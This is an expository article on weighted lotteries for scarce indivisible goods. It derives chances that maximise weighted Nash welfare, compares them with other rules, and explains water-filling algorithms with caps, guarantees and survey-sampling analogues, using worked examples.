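# Maximising a weighted product to share out chances fairly: Nash welfare, proportional fairness and water-filling

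## Sharing out chances when there are too few places

A weighted lottery allocates a scarce good that can't be divided, such as a visa, a donor kidney, a school place or a seat on a citizens' panel, by a random draw in which some people have larger chances than others. The designer has to decide how large each person's chance should be. One answer, which draws on bargaining theory and the economics of fair division, is to raise each person's chance to a power that expresses how much that person counts, multiply the results, and pick the chances that maximise the product. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who derived it from axioms about bargaining.

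Suppose that four people, A, B, C and D, want to join a treatment programme with two places. Half a place is worth nothing to anyone, so the organiser has to set each person's chance of getting a whole one. The organiser has given A a weight of 4, B 3, C 2 and D 1, perhaps because A is the most ill and D the least. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the weights.

The case for holding a lottery, rather than simply admitting A and B, is easiest to see when everyone has an equal claim. *Allocative fairness* (2025) defines a claim as a reason why an individual ought to receive a good. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders (2008) considers two people with equal claims to one good. Giving them half each would be ideal, but the good cannot be divided. Giving it to neither would keep them equal but waste it. The remaining option is to give each an equal chance, which Saunders calls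 a "surrogate satisfaction", second best to getting the good. He also holds that the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none.

Hersch and Rowe make a similar point in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*. They call chances a "secondary good", which an organiser can still share out fairly when there is not enough of the good itself. They limit the argument to real scarcity. The US National Park Service allows 503 private rafting trips through the Grand Canyon each year and received over 20,000 applications in 2015, so an equal lottery would have given each application about one chance in forty at best, and most applicants will never go. With COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, by contrast, everyone who wanted a dose could eventually have one. People only had to share the waiting time, and Hersch and Rowe think a queue does this better than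 a lottery.

None of this explains why a person with a stronger claim should get a larger chance rather than the good itself. The usual starting point is the philosopher John Broome, who asked in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) when, if ever, fairness requires a random choice. He later defended lotteries weighted by the strength of people's claims. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) describes such lotteries as a surrogate for satisfying those claims in proportion. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* reports on a large US health system that ran a weighted lottery for a scarce drug. Extra weight for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods made them more likely to be offered the drug and more likely to receive it.

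### Selection probability, places, weight and cap

A person's *selection probability*, written p_i for person i, is the chance that they receive the good. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, a study of how to draw citizens' panels, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) define it as the sum of the probabilities of all panels that include person i. Suppose there are four people and two places, and the organiser draws the pair A and B with probability 0.4 and each of the pairs A and C, A and D, and B and C with probability 0.2. A belongs to three of these pairs, so A's selection probability is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The same sum gives B 0.6, C 0.4 and D 0.2.

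Those four numbers add up to 2, which is the number of *places*, k. They have to. Every pair contains two people, so the probability of each pair enters the totals of two people; the probabilities of the pairs add up to 1, so the totals add up to 2. The same reasoning works for any number of places, as long as the draw always fills them all:

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n = k

An equal share is therefore k/n, or one half for the four patients. The chances also have a fixed total, so one person's chance can rise only if someone else's falls.

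The *weight* w_i is a positive number that sets how much person i counts. Suksompong and Teh (2022), in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations*, use weights to represent entitlements, which may differ because, for example, partners put different sums into a joint venture or the recipients are districts of different sizes. Only the ratios between weights matter here, so weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would lead to the same chances as 4, 3, 2 and 1.

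Finally, each person has a *cap*, c_i, the highest selection probability that person may have. No cap can exceed 1, but simple rules easily break this limit. If A had a weight of 7 and the others had 1 each, chances in proportion to weight would give A 7/10 of the two places, a "probability" of 1.4. An organiser may also want caps below 1. Baharav and Flanigan point out that very high chances on a citizens' panel encourage cheating, since a volunteer who can guess which kinds of people the panel lacks may pretend to be one of them. The caps must add up to at least k, or some places will stay empty. For the four patients, every cap is 1.

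### Three ways to set the chances

An organiser who wants the chances to do as much weighted good as possible might maximise the *weighted sum*, 4p_A + 3p_B + 2p_C + p_D. Moving one percentage point of chance from D to A subtracts 0.01 and adds 0.04, whatever their current chances. Any move from a lower weight to a higher one likewise raises the sum, so the organiser should keep making such moves until A and B are certain of places. The chances, in the order A, B, C, D, are then (1, 1, 0, 0), and no draw is needed.

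Maximising the *minimum*, the lowest chance that anyone has, gives each person a chance of one half. The total of the chances is fixed, so if anyone had more than half, someone else would have less. Baharav and Flanigan use the lowest chance to measure how fair a selection method is, and this makes good sense when all the volunteers have the same claim to take part. But it ignores the weights, so A gets the same chance as D despite having four times the weight.

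The *weighted product* puts the weights in the exponents:

p_A⁴ × p_B³ × p_C² × p_D

The weighted product is largest at (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), where each person's chance is 0.2 times their weight. The next section proves this with a short calculation. The three sets of chances score as follows on all three measures.

| Chances of A, B, C, D | Weighted sum | Lowest chance | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
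| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.00283 |

Only the order of the figures in the last column matters. They are not probabilities, and in particular they are not the chance that all four people get in, which is zero.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because maximising the minimum can also take the weights into account if we maximise the lowest ratio of chance to weight. For the four patients, this also gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), so the simple case does not show that multiplying is the only way to get proportional chances. The two approaches give different results in harder problems, for instance where one outcome benefits several people at once.

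### Why nobody is left with no chance

A single zero makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does. Any set of chances in which all four people have something scores more than zero. The maximum therefore cannot include a zero, provided that it is possible to give everyone some chance in the first place and that every weight is positive. (A weight of zero would turn that person's factor into 1, whatever their chance.)

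Logarithms show how the pressure builds up before a chance reaches zero. They turn multiplication into addition and exponents into multipliers, so the logarithm of the weighted product is

4 log p_A + 3 log p_B + 2 log p_C + log p_D

The chances that maximise this weighted sum of logarithms also maximise the weighted product, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.1 is about −2.3, that of 0.01 about −4.6 and that of 0.001 about −6.9. Each tenfold cut in a person's chance therefore lowers the sum by about 2.3 times that person's weight, and the sum falls without limit as the chance approaches 0. Raising a person's chance can add only a limited amount, because no chance can exceed 1, where the logarithm is 0.

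The chances (0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02) give a weighted sum of 6.92, close to the maximum of 7. Compared with one half each, A and B together gain about 4.7 on the logarithmic scale, while C and D together lose about 9.7, so the weighted product falls to less than a hundredth of its value. An organiser who cares about the product would therefore reject these chances, even though they nearly maximise the sum.

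Maximising the product gives everyone some chance, but that chance can be very small. If D's weight were 0.01 instead of 1, D's chance at the maximum would be about 1 in 450, which may be too small to be worth turning up for. How far each person's chance is from zero depends on the weights, which have to be chosen separately.

Multiplying also cancels out some differences that an organiser might care about. In the antibody lottery, Black patients were less likely than others to receive the drug once the health system had allocated it to them. Suppose that D, if selected, had only a 50% chance of being treated. D's chance of treatment would be half of p_D, which would halve the product of everyone's chances of treatment for every possible setting of the selection probabilities. The ranking of those settings would not change, so D's selection probability would stay at 0.2. An organiser who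 wanted to compensate D would have to raise D's weight or remove the obstacle to treatment.

### Before the draw and after it

Everything so far concerns the chances people hold *ex ante*, before the draw. *Ex post*, after the draw, two of them have a place and two do not. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) connects the two stages by treating a lottery as an average of its possible final allocations. An entry of 0.8 in that average means an 80% probability of a whole place, though it can also be read as eight tenths of a place. A lottery can look very different at the two stages. If an organiser picks one person at random and gives them every good, nobody has reason to envy anyone else's chances before the draw, but afterwards one person has everything.

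The weighted product here multiplies people's chances of getting a place. Multiplying their final results instead would be useless, because the product would always be 0. If a place counts as 1 and no place as 0, a draw that picks A and B gives 1⁴ × 1³ × 0² × 0 = 0. Any other pair also gives 0, and so does leaving both places empty. The average over the draw is therefore 0 for every lottery over pairs, so this measure rates them all equally, and no better than leaving both places empty.

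Researchers who allocate goods without a lottery run into the same problem and need an extra rule. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) gives an example in which two people want the same item and nothing else, so one of them must end with nothing and every allocation has a product of zero. Its remedy is to make the number of people who get something as large as possible, and then to maximise the product over those people. Suksompong and Teh use the same rule in the weighted version. It works well enough when people can receive bundles of different sizes, but it doesn't help choose between the four patients. Every pair serves two people, each with a result of 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so all six pairs tie again and A's larger weight makes no difference.

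People disagree about whether chances deserve this much attention. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the best-known example, from the economist Peter Diamond. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen outright, or it can toss a coin. John Harsanyi had argued that a rational society should rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities (the average benefit each can expect). With equal weights, that sum is the same for both policies, because exactly one person gets the good either way. Many people nevertheless think the coin toss is better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance. The product of the chances is also higher for the coin toss, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, than for the outright gift, at 1 × 0 = 0. An even split gives a higher product than any other split.

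Epstein and Segal turn this preference for the coin toss into an axiom. When society is indifferent between two options and at least two people disagree about which is better, society must prefer an even lottery between them to either one. Harsanyi rejected the criticism, arguing in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial randomness leads to very counterintuitive policies. Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to maximise a product of chances. Accepting Diamond's verdict does not settle the case of the four patients either, because his two citizens are identical. Someone can think a coin toss is right between equals and still think that A and B, who have the larger weights, should get the two places outright.

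## The allocation that maximises the weighted product

If each of the four patients starts with a chance of one half, the organiser can increase the weighted sum of logarithms by moving a little chance from D to A. The natural logarithm of p rises at a rate of 1/p, so each person's term in the sum rises at a rate of w_i/p_i. That rate is 4/0.5 = 8 for A and 1/0.5 = 2 for D, so moving one percentage point adds about 0.08 to A's term and subtracts about 0.02 from D's. Each further move increases the sum by less, because A's rate falls as A's chance grows and D's rate rises as D's chance shrinks. The organiser can keep improving the sum until the rate is the same for everyone.

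Lagrange's method, which finds the maximum of a function whose variables must satisfy an equation, turns this into a formula. Here the equation is that the chances add up to k. The method subtracts λ times the excess over k, where λ is a number still to be found, and looks for the point where the slope is zero in every direction:

Σ w_i log p_i − λ(Σ p_i − k)

The slope with respect to p_i is w_i/p_i − λ, so at the maximum

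w_i / p_i = λ for every person i

Each chance is therefore w_i/λ. Write W for the total weight. Adding up the chances gives W/λ, which has to equal k, so λ = W/k and

p_i = k w_i / W

For the four patients, W is 10 and k is 2, so λ is 5 and each person's chance is their weight divided by 5, which gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The formula works without adjustment only if nobody's result exceeds their cap.

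The result is older than most of the literature on fair division. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, used it to work out how a gambler should split his money between bets. He stated it in one line and remarked that it follows from the convexity of the logarithm. A fuller proof is useful because it also shows how much the weighted product falls under any other choice of chances.

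### The cost of other chances

Turn the weights and the chances into shares that each add up to 1. Person i's share of the weight is s_i = w_i/W, and their share of the places is r_i = p_i/k. The formula above says that the two should be equal. If they are not, the weighted sum of logarithms falls short of its value at the proportional chances by

W × Σ s_i log(s_i / r_i)

The sum in this expression is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the shares r from the shares s. It measures how far one set of shares is from another, and it is never negative. To see why, take one fact about the natural logarithm: log x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. (The curve of the logarithm touches the straight line x − 1 at that point and lies below it everywhere else.) Put x = r_i/s_i, multiply by s_i and add up over everyone:

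Σ s_i log(r_i / s_i) ≤ Σ (r_i − s_i) = 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is minus the relative entropy, so the relative entropy is at least 0. It is 0 only if r_i = s_i for every person, so any other chances give a smaller weighted product than the proportional ones.

*Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* (Brown, Laddha and colleagues, 2024) gives the relative entropy between a set of weights and equal shares as log n − Σ s_i log(1/s_i), where s_i is each weight divided by the total W. For weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is 1.386 − 1.280 = 0.106. Multiplying by W = 10 gives a shortfall of 1.06 in the logarithm of the weighted product, so equal chances achieve 34% of the maximum product.

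That percentage is not very informative, because it depends on the scale of the weights. Rescaling the weights to 8, 6, 4 and 2 would leave the best chances unchanged, but equal chances would then reach only 12% of the maximum. A more useful measure is the number of places the organiser could give up, while sharing the rest in proportion to weight, before the product fell to its value under equal chances. Reducing every chance by the same fraction changes the logarithm of the product by W times the logarithm of the fraction that remains. Equal chances lower it by W times the relative entropy D, so W cancels and the organiser could give up k(1 − e^(−D)) places.

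| Chances of A, B, C, D | Shortfall in the sum of logarithms | Equivalent loss of places, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 6.01 | 0.90 |

By this measure, an organiser who ignores the weights wastes about a fifth of a place. Moving five percentage points from A to D wastes less than a hundredth of a place. Small departures from the maximum waste little because the gains and losses there almost cancel, so an organiser who can only guess at the weights need not worry much about small errors.

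All of this assumes that the organiser can divide chances as finely as necessary. With whole items, maximising the product can produce shares that are far from proportional. Suppose eleven people share eleven identical items, and one person has a weight of 10 while the others have 1 each. The first person has half the total weight, so a proportional share would be five and a half items. But the product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so maximising it gives everyone exactly one item. *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) proves that an allocation that maximises the product can fail several relaxed standards of proportionality when the items are identical.

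The maximum is also hard to compute when items must be given out whole. Brown and colleagues' algorithm gets within a factor of about 5e^(2D) of the best weighted geometric mean, where D is the relative entropy between the weights and equal shares. For weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that factor is about 6.2. The formula for chances gives the exact maximum with one division per person.

### Why a larger benefit does not bring a larger chance

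In the first section, an obstacle that halved D's chance of treatment left D's selection probability unchanged. The same thing happens with any constant that multiplies a person's utility. Suppose that a place is worth u_i to person i and that no place is worth 0. Person i's expected utility is then u_i p_i, and its weighted logarithm splits in two:

w_i log(u_i p_i) = w_i log u_i + w_i log p_i

The first term adds the same amount to the total whatever chances the organiser chooses, so it doesn't affect which chances are best. A's exponent is 4, so if the treatment did A ten times as much good, the product would be 10,000 times as large for every possible lottery, and A's best chance would still be 0.8.

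Raising a person's weight has a different effect. If D's weight goes from 1 to 2, the total weight becomes 11 and the chances become 0.73, 0.55, 0.36 and 0.36. D's chance rises by about four fifths, and A, B and C each lose an eleventh of theirs.

Kelly's gambler faces the same problem. In the version in Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026), he spreads all his money over the horses in a race, and the money he put on the winner comes back multiplied by that horse's odds. His long-run growth rate is the sum, over the horses, of each horse's probability of winning times the logarithm of the fraction of his money staked on it times its odds. The probabilities are the weights and the odds are only multipliers, so, as Kelly wrote, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" He should stake 30% of his money on a horse with a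 30% chance of winning.

The result depends on Kelly's assumption that the track takes no cut. If it does take a cut, the gambler may do better to keep some cash. The odds then affect his best bets, because his wealth after the race is the cash plus the winnings and no longer a multiple of his stake. The multiplier drops out only when it multiplies the whole of a person's utility.

Many people will find it odd that the size of a benefit makes no difference to the chances. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) considers two people who would get utilities of u and v from a single good. If the first person gets the good with probability p and the weights are equal, the product is p(1 − p)uv, which is largest when p is one half, whatever u and v are. If the utilities are 30 and 15, each person gets half a chance, and their expected utilities are 15 and 7.5. Segal prefers to maximise the sum of the square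 roots of expected utilities, which gives chances of two thirds and one third.

An organiser who agrees with Segal about this case can still use the weighted product by giving the two people weights of 2 and 1. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a rule of this kind for sharing out advertising, in which the exponent grows with the advertiser's value. But putting benefits in the exponents requires a common scale, since someone has to decide that 30 for one person is twice as much as 15 for another. When benefits are only multipliers, each person's utility can be in different units. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* that the choice of units then does not affect which allocation is best.

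### People who need different amounts

So far everyone has needed exactly one place. Suppose now that person i uses an amount a_i of some resource if selected, such as nursing hours or space in a boat, and that the organiser has a budget B. The chances must satisfy

Σ a_i p_i = B

This keeps the expected use within the budget, though a particular draw may use more or less. Write x_i = a_i p_i for person i's expected use. Then p_i is x_i divided by a_i, and 1/a_i is just another constant multiplier, which has no effect on the best choice of x_i. The problem is therefore the original one with B in place of k, so x_i = B w_i/W and

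p_i = B w_i / (W a_i)

Each person's *expected use of the resource* is now proportional to their weight. Their chance is proportional to weight divided by need.

Suppose that A needs a place for twice as long as the others, so that a_A is 2, while the budget B is still 2. A's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chances of B, C and D do not change. If the organiser thinks this unfair, A's weight has to rise a lot. A weight of 24 would bring A back to 0.8, but it would cut everyone else's chance by two thirds.

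Segal proves the version with equal weights and a budget of 1, where the formula becomes p_i = 1/(n a_i). He also shows that the product is the only measure of social welfare that always gives these chances, apart from measures that rank outcomes identically. He doubts that these are the right chances. In a related example of his, where the good can be divided, two patients share 180 units of a drug and will live only as long as their supply lasts. One needs one unit a day and the other needs nine. Maximising the product of their survival times gives each of them 90 units, so the first lives 90 days and the second 10. Equalising their survival times would give each 18 days. Segal's square-root rule gives the first patient 162 days and the second 2, which he thinks more reasonable because equality would sacrifice so many days of life. Maximising the product gives 100 days of life in total,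 compared with 36 under equal survival times and 164 under the square-root rule.

By default, Wi-Fi gives each device an equal number of turns to transmit, so a slow device sends about as much data as a fast one but uses far more airtime. In *Rigorous and Practical Proportional-fair Allocation for Multi-rate Wi-Fi*, Patras, Garcia-Saavedra and colleagues (2014) instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of the devices' data rates and proved that every device then gets equal airtime. They tested this with eight devices running at speeds from 6 to 54 megabits per second. In one test, the faster devices sent up to 120% more data than under the default settings, while the slower ones lost very little. Dividing airtime equally looks attractive here, partly because a slow connection is less serious than an early death.

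### Sharing water by right

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to irrigation, where farmers share a fixed volume of water. The value of water to each farm depends on the crop, the season and the rain, and a regulator has no good way to compare these benefits between farms. The paper therefore maximises the product of the farmers' benefits, with each benefit raised to the power of that farmer's water rights.

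Suppose three farms hold rights of 50, 30 and 20, which serve as the weights, and there are 1,000 units of water. If farm i gains b_i from each unit, and having no water counts as zero, its utility is b_i x_i. The b_i only multiply the weighted product by a constant, so the farms receive 500, 300 and 200 units whether the first farm grows expensive grapes or cheap hay. In a drought that leaves 600 units, they receive 300, 180 and 120, so each loses 40%. Shilov and colleagues point out that water authorities around the world already share water in proportion to rights. Their derivation gives a rationale for that practice, but it takes the rights as given, so anyone who thinks the rights are unjust will also think the shares are unjust.

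The allocation depends heavily on where zero utility is set. Farmers have costs at the start of the season, and a regulator could count a farm's utility from the point where it breaks even. Suppose the first farm needs 200 units to cover its costs and the others have none. The maximising allocation then gives the first farm those 200 units and divides the remaining 800 among all three farms in proportion to their rights, for totals of 600, 240 and 160. The benefit per unit now affects the shares too. If the first farm's profit on each unit of water doubles, it needs only 100 units to break even, and its total falls to 550. A farm that makes better use of water would get less of it, and every farm would have a reason to exaggerate its costs. Shilov and colleagues leave these costs out because they argue that a planner would struggle to verify them and that only the rights should determine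 the shares.

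## Computing shares by water-filling when each person has a limit

Suppose five people apply for three places. Kim has a weight of 10, Lee 6, Mia 2, and Noor and Omar 1 each, so the total weight is 20. The formula from the previous section multiplies each weight by 3/20 and gives chances of (1.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15). A chance cannot exceed 1, so the organiser has to cut Kim's to 1 and share the spare half place among the others, but some of them may then exceed their own caps.

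We now maximise the weighted sum of logarithms when the chances add up to k and each person's chance p_i is at most their cap c_i. If the caps add up to exactly k, everyone gets their cap. From here on, we assume the caps add up to more than k.

### The formula with caps

Lagrange's method deals with equations, and a cap is an inequality. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the method by giving each cap a multiplier of its own, μ_i, which is never negative and is zero for anyone below their cap. The condition on the slopes becomes

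w_i / p_i = λ + μ_i

Anyone below their cap has μ_i = 0, so their chance is w_i/λ. At least one person is below their cap, because the caps add up to more than k, so λ is positive. Write t for 1/λ. Then everyone below their cap has p_i = w_i t. For someone at their cap, w_i/c_i is at least λ, which means that w_i t is at least c_i. One formula covers both cases:

p_i = min(c_i, w_i t)

The number t is the water level. As t rises from 0, the total of these chances rises continuously from 0 until everyone reaches their cap, when it equals the sum of the caps. Since k lies between 0 and that sum, exactly one level fills all k places.

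To check that these chances really are the best, compare them with any other permitted chances q_i. The inequality log x ≤ x − 1 gives

Σ w_i log(q_i / p_i) ≤ Σ w_i (q_i − p_i) / p_i = λ Σ (q_i − p_i) + Σ μ_i (q_i − p_i)

The λ term is zero, because both sets of chances add up to k. The μ term cannot be positive, because μ_i is zero unless person i is at their cap, and q_i cannot exceed that cap. So no other chances give a larger weighted product. No other chances give an equal product either, because log x = x − 1 only when x = 1.

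For the five applicants, the level is 0.25 and the chances are (1, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Kim and Lee are certain to get places, and the other three share the third place in proportion to their weights. Extra weight makes no difference once someone has reached their cap, so Kim's weight could be 1,000 and all five chances would stay the same. Kim also gets less chance per unit of weight than Noor, 0.1 against 0.25. In a market for chances, this difference would appear as money that Kim cannot spend.

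### Vessels filled to one level

The name "water-filling" comes from picturing a vessel for each person, with width w_i and height c_i/w_i, so that its area is c_i. The vessels have lids and are connected at the bottom. When k units of water are poured in, the water rises to the same height t in every vessel that still has room. A vessel filled to height t holds w_i t, and a full one holds c_i, so the amount of water in each vessel is that person's chance.

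Kim's vessel is 10 wide and 0.1 high, Lee's is 6 wide and about 0.17 high, Mia's is 2 wide and 0.5 high, and Noor's and Omar's are each 1 wide and 1 high. As the water rises, Kim's vessel fills first and Lee's next. Their lids keep out any more water, so the rest goes into the three narrower vessels, where it stops at a height of 0.25. People with large weights reach their caps early because their vessels are wide and shallow, and a low cap has the same effect because it makes a vessel shallower.

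More places mean more water and a higher level, so an extra place never reduces anyone's chance. If someone withdraws, their water flows to the others, so nobody else's chance falls.

### Three ways to find the level

Repeated clipping is what most people would try first:

1. Divide the places that remain by the total weight of the people who remain. The result is a trial level.
2. Multiply each remaining person's weight by the trial level.
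3. If nobody exceeds their cap, stop.
4. Otherwise, give everyone who exceeds their cap exactly that cap. Subtract those caps from the places, set those people aside, and go back to step 1.

| Round | Places left | Weight left | Trial level | Kim | Lee | Mia | Noor | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 1 (set) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
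| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 (set) | 1 (set) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every round except the last sets at least one person aside, and the last person can never exceed their cap, so n people need at most n rounds. In the worst case, only one person reaches a cap in each round, and the work grows with n². *New Viewpoint and Algorithms for Water-Filling Solutions in Wireless Communications* (2018) gives almost the same worst case, K − 1 rounds, for an iterative method that covers weighted problems. A lottery with a thousand applicants needs at most about half a million multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly.

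Sorting avoids the repeated passes:

1. Calculate c_i/w_i for each person. This is the level at which they reach their cap. Sort the people from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Divide the places that remain by the weight that remains to get a trial level.
3. If the next person's c_i/w_i is no higher than the trial level, give them their cap, subtract it from the places and their weight from the total, and go back to step 2.
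4. Otherwise stop. Everyone who remains gets their weight times the trial level.

The scan can stop at the first person who stays below their cap, because everyone after them reaches their cap at a higher level. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and the scan takes time proportional to n. For the five applicants, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 1. The scan gives Kim and Lee their caps and stops at Mia, whose value of 0.5 is above the trial level of 0.25.

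Bisection searches for the level directly:

1. Start with a low level of 0 and a high level equal to the largest c_i/w_i, at which everyone has their cap.
2. Take the level halfway between them and add up min(c_i, w_i t) over everyone.
3. If the total is less than k, make this the new low level. If it is more than k, make it the new high level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two levels are as close together as necessary.

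Each bisection step takes time proportional to n, and twenty steps narrow the range by a factor of about a million. The resulting level is approximate, but once the organiser knows who has reached a cap, one division gives the exact level.

If Mia has a cap of 0.4, clipping goes through the same three rounds, but the 0.5 she gets in the third is above her cap. Setting her chance to 0.4 leaves 0.6 of a place for Noor and Omar, who get 0.3 each, so the chances are (1, 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Bisection tries levels of 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, for which the chances add up to 3.4, 2.9, 3.15 and 3.025, and converges on a level of 0.3.

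The multiplier μ_i is the rate at which the weighted sum of logarithms increases as person i's cap rises. Mia's is 2/0.4 − 1/0.3, or about 1.67, so raising her cap by one percentage point would add about 0.017 to the sum. Her cap lowers the weighted product by about 8% compared with having no cap.

### Why clipping never has to be undone

Clipping assigns people their caps based on a trial level that is later revised. These assignments remain correct because the level only rises, so anyone who reaches their cap at a trial level also reaches it at the final level.

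Suppose that in some round K places and a total weight of W remain, so the trial level is t = K/W. Let S be the set of people who exceed their caps at that level. Each of them has c_i < w_i t, so their caps add up to less than t times their total weight. The next level is

t' = (K − Σ_S c_i) / (W − Σ_S w_i)

The numerator is greater than K − t Σ_S w_i, which equals t(W − Σ_S w_i) because K = tW, so t' is greater than t. Each person whom the organiser clips was due more than their cap, and the surplus raises the level for everyone else.

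Anyone who exceeded their cap at an earlier, lower level would exceed it by even more at the final one, so the organiser never has to unclip them. When clipping stops, everyone therefore has min(c_i, w_i t) at the final level, and the chances add up to k. Only one set of chances fits that description, and it is the one that maximises the weighted product. (The denominator can't reach zero. If everyone exceeded their cap in the same round, the remaining caps would add up to less than the remaining places.)

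The proof covers the whole loop, and an organiser who stops early gets a wrong answer. Stopping after Kim's chance is cut to 1 gives (1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15), which adds up to 2.5, so on average half a place stays empty. Lee, who should be certain of a place, has a one in ten chance of missing out. Sharing Kim's surplus once and cutting Lee's 1.2 to 1 gives (1, 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), which still leaves a fifth of a place empty on average. Multiplying the five chances from the first cut by 3/2.5 brings the total back to 3, but it also raises Kim's chance to 1.2, above the limit of 1.

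### Take-all units in survey sampling

Survey statisticians use the same procedure. An office that samples businesses may give each firm a chance of selection in proportion to its revenue, and the largest firms then get a calculated chance above 1. CRAN's *Take-all units*, a guide that comes with a package for the statistical language R, describes the usual remedy, which is to move these firms into a "take-all" group that always enters the sample, recalculate the chances of the rest, and repeat until all of those are below 1. With three units of sizes 1, 2 and 3 and a sample of three, the first calculation gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Removing only the largest unit leaves 0.67 and 1.33, so a second pass is needed.

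*Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) solves a similar problem to get a precise estimate rather than a fair lottery. It minimises a sum of terms p_k σ_k²/q_k, where p_k is the weight of group k, σ_k² is a variance and q_k is the group's sampling probability. The solution is q_k = min(1, cσ_k), with exactly one value of c that meets the budget. So some people can stop at a cap while the others rise together even when the objective has no logarithms. The logarithm only makes chances below the cap proportional to the weights.

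The sampling literature also describes a way the procedure can go wrong. In sequential Poisson sampling, it can be useful to take every unit whose chance is at least 1 − α, for some small α, and not only those at 1 or above. An example on CRAN has 13 units, with sizes 1 to 8, 9.5, 10, 20, 20 and 30, a sample of eight, and α = 0.15, which gives a threshold of 0.85. The first round takes the three largest units. Five places are left for the other ten units, and those of sizes 10 and 9.5 now have chances of 0.90 and 0.86, so the usual algorithm takes both. But if it had taken only the unit of size 10, four places would have been left for nine units, and the unit of size 9.5 should have stayed in the draw because its chance would have been 0.84, below the threshold.

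The proof fails here because it assumes that clipping lowers a person's chance. Rounding a unit up from 0.90 to 1 instead takes 0.10 from the others. The level falls from 5/55.5 = 0.0901 to 4/45.5 = 0.0879, so a unit that was above the threshold at the old level can be below it at the new one. In CRAN's example, each of the eight smallest units loses about 5% of its chance because of the mistake.

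CRAN's solution considers the units one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, and the manual for the R function *inclusion_prob* describes the same approach, with a default α of 0.001. This works for businesses but would be a poor rule for people because, according to the manual, the position of the units breaks ties between units of the same size when α is above 0. Suppose two people with weights of 9 and two with weights of 1 are competing for two places, and α is again 0.15. Both of the heavier people start with a chance of 0.9. The rule makes whoever comes first on the list certain of a place, and the other's chance drops to 9/11, or 0.82, which is too low to round up. An organiser can avoid this unequal treatment by clipping only the people who reach their caps.

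### Minimum guarantees and chances people already have

An organiser may also want to guarantee everyone a minimum chance, l_i. The guarantees must add up to no more than k. The same reasoning as before then gives

p_i = min(c_i, max(l_i, w_i t))

Guarantees can lower the level because they use up chance that would otherwise go to other people. Suppose that Noor and Omar are each guaranteed 0.4, and every cap is 1 again. Without the guarantee they would have 0.25 each, so the others have to give up 0.3 in total. The correct shares are (1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4), with a level of 0.15, so Lee drops below the cap. Keeping both Kim and Lee at 1 would wrongly take the whole 0.3 from Mia, leaving her with 0.2.

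Clipping alone may fail here, because the proof that it works requires the level to keep rising. Bisection still works with the new formula, because raising the level never lowers anyone's chance. If everyone is at a cap or a guarantee, a range of levels may give a total of k, but each person's chance is the same throughout that range.

A similar formula applies when people already have some chance, b_i, and the organiser is sharing out more. If x_i is the addition, the organiser maximises the weighted sum of log(b_i + x_i), which gives

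x_i = max(0, w_i t − b_i)

Each person's total is then the larger of b_i and w_i t, as if b_i were a guarantee. Take the four patients A, B, C and D from the earlier sections, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose each already has a chance of 0.25 from an equal division of one place, and the organiser now has a second place to share out. The level t is 0.194, and the additions are 0.53, 0.33, 0.14 and 0. D gets nothing new because D's 0.25 is already more than the 0.2 that two places would give in proportion to weight. An addition of zero is possible here because D's total stays at 0.25, so the product isn't zero.

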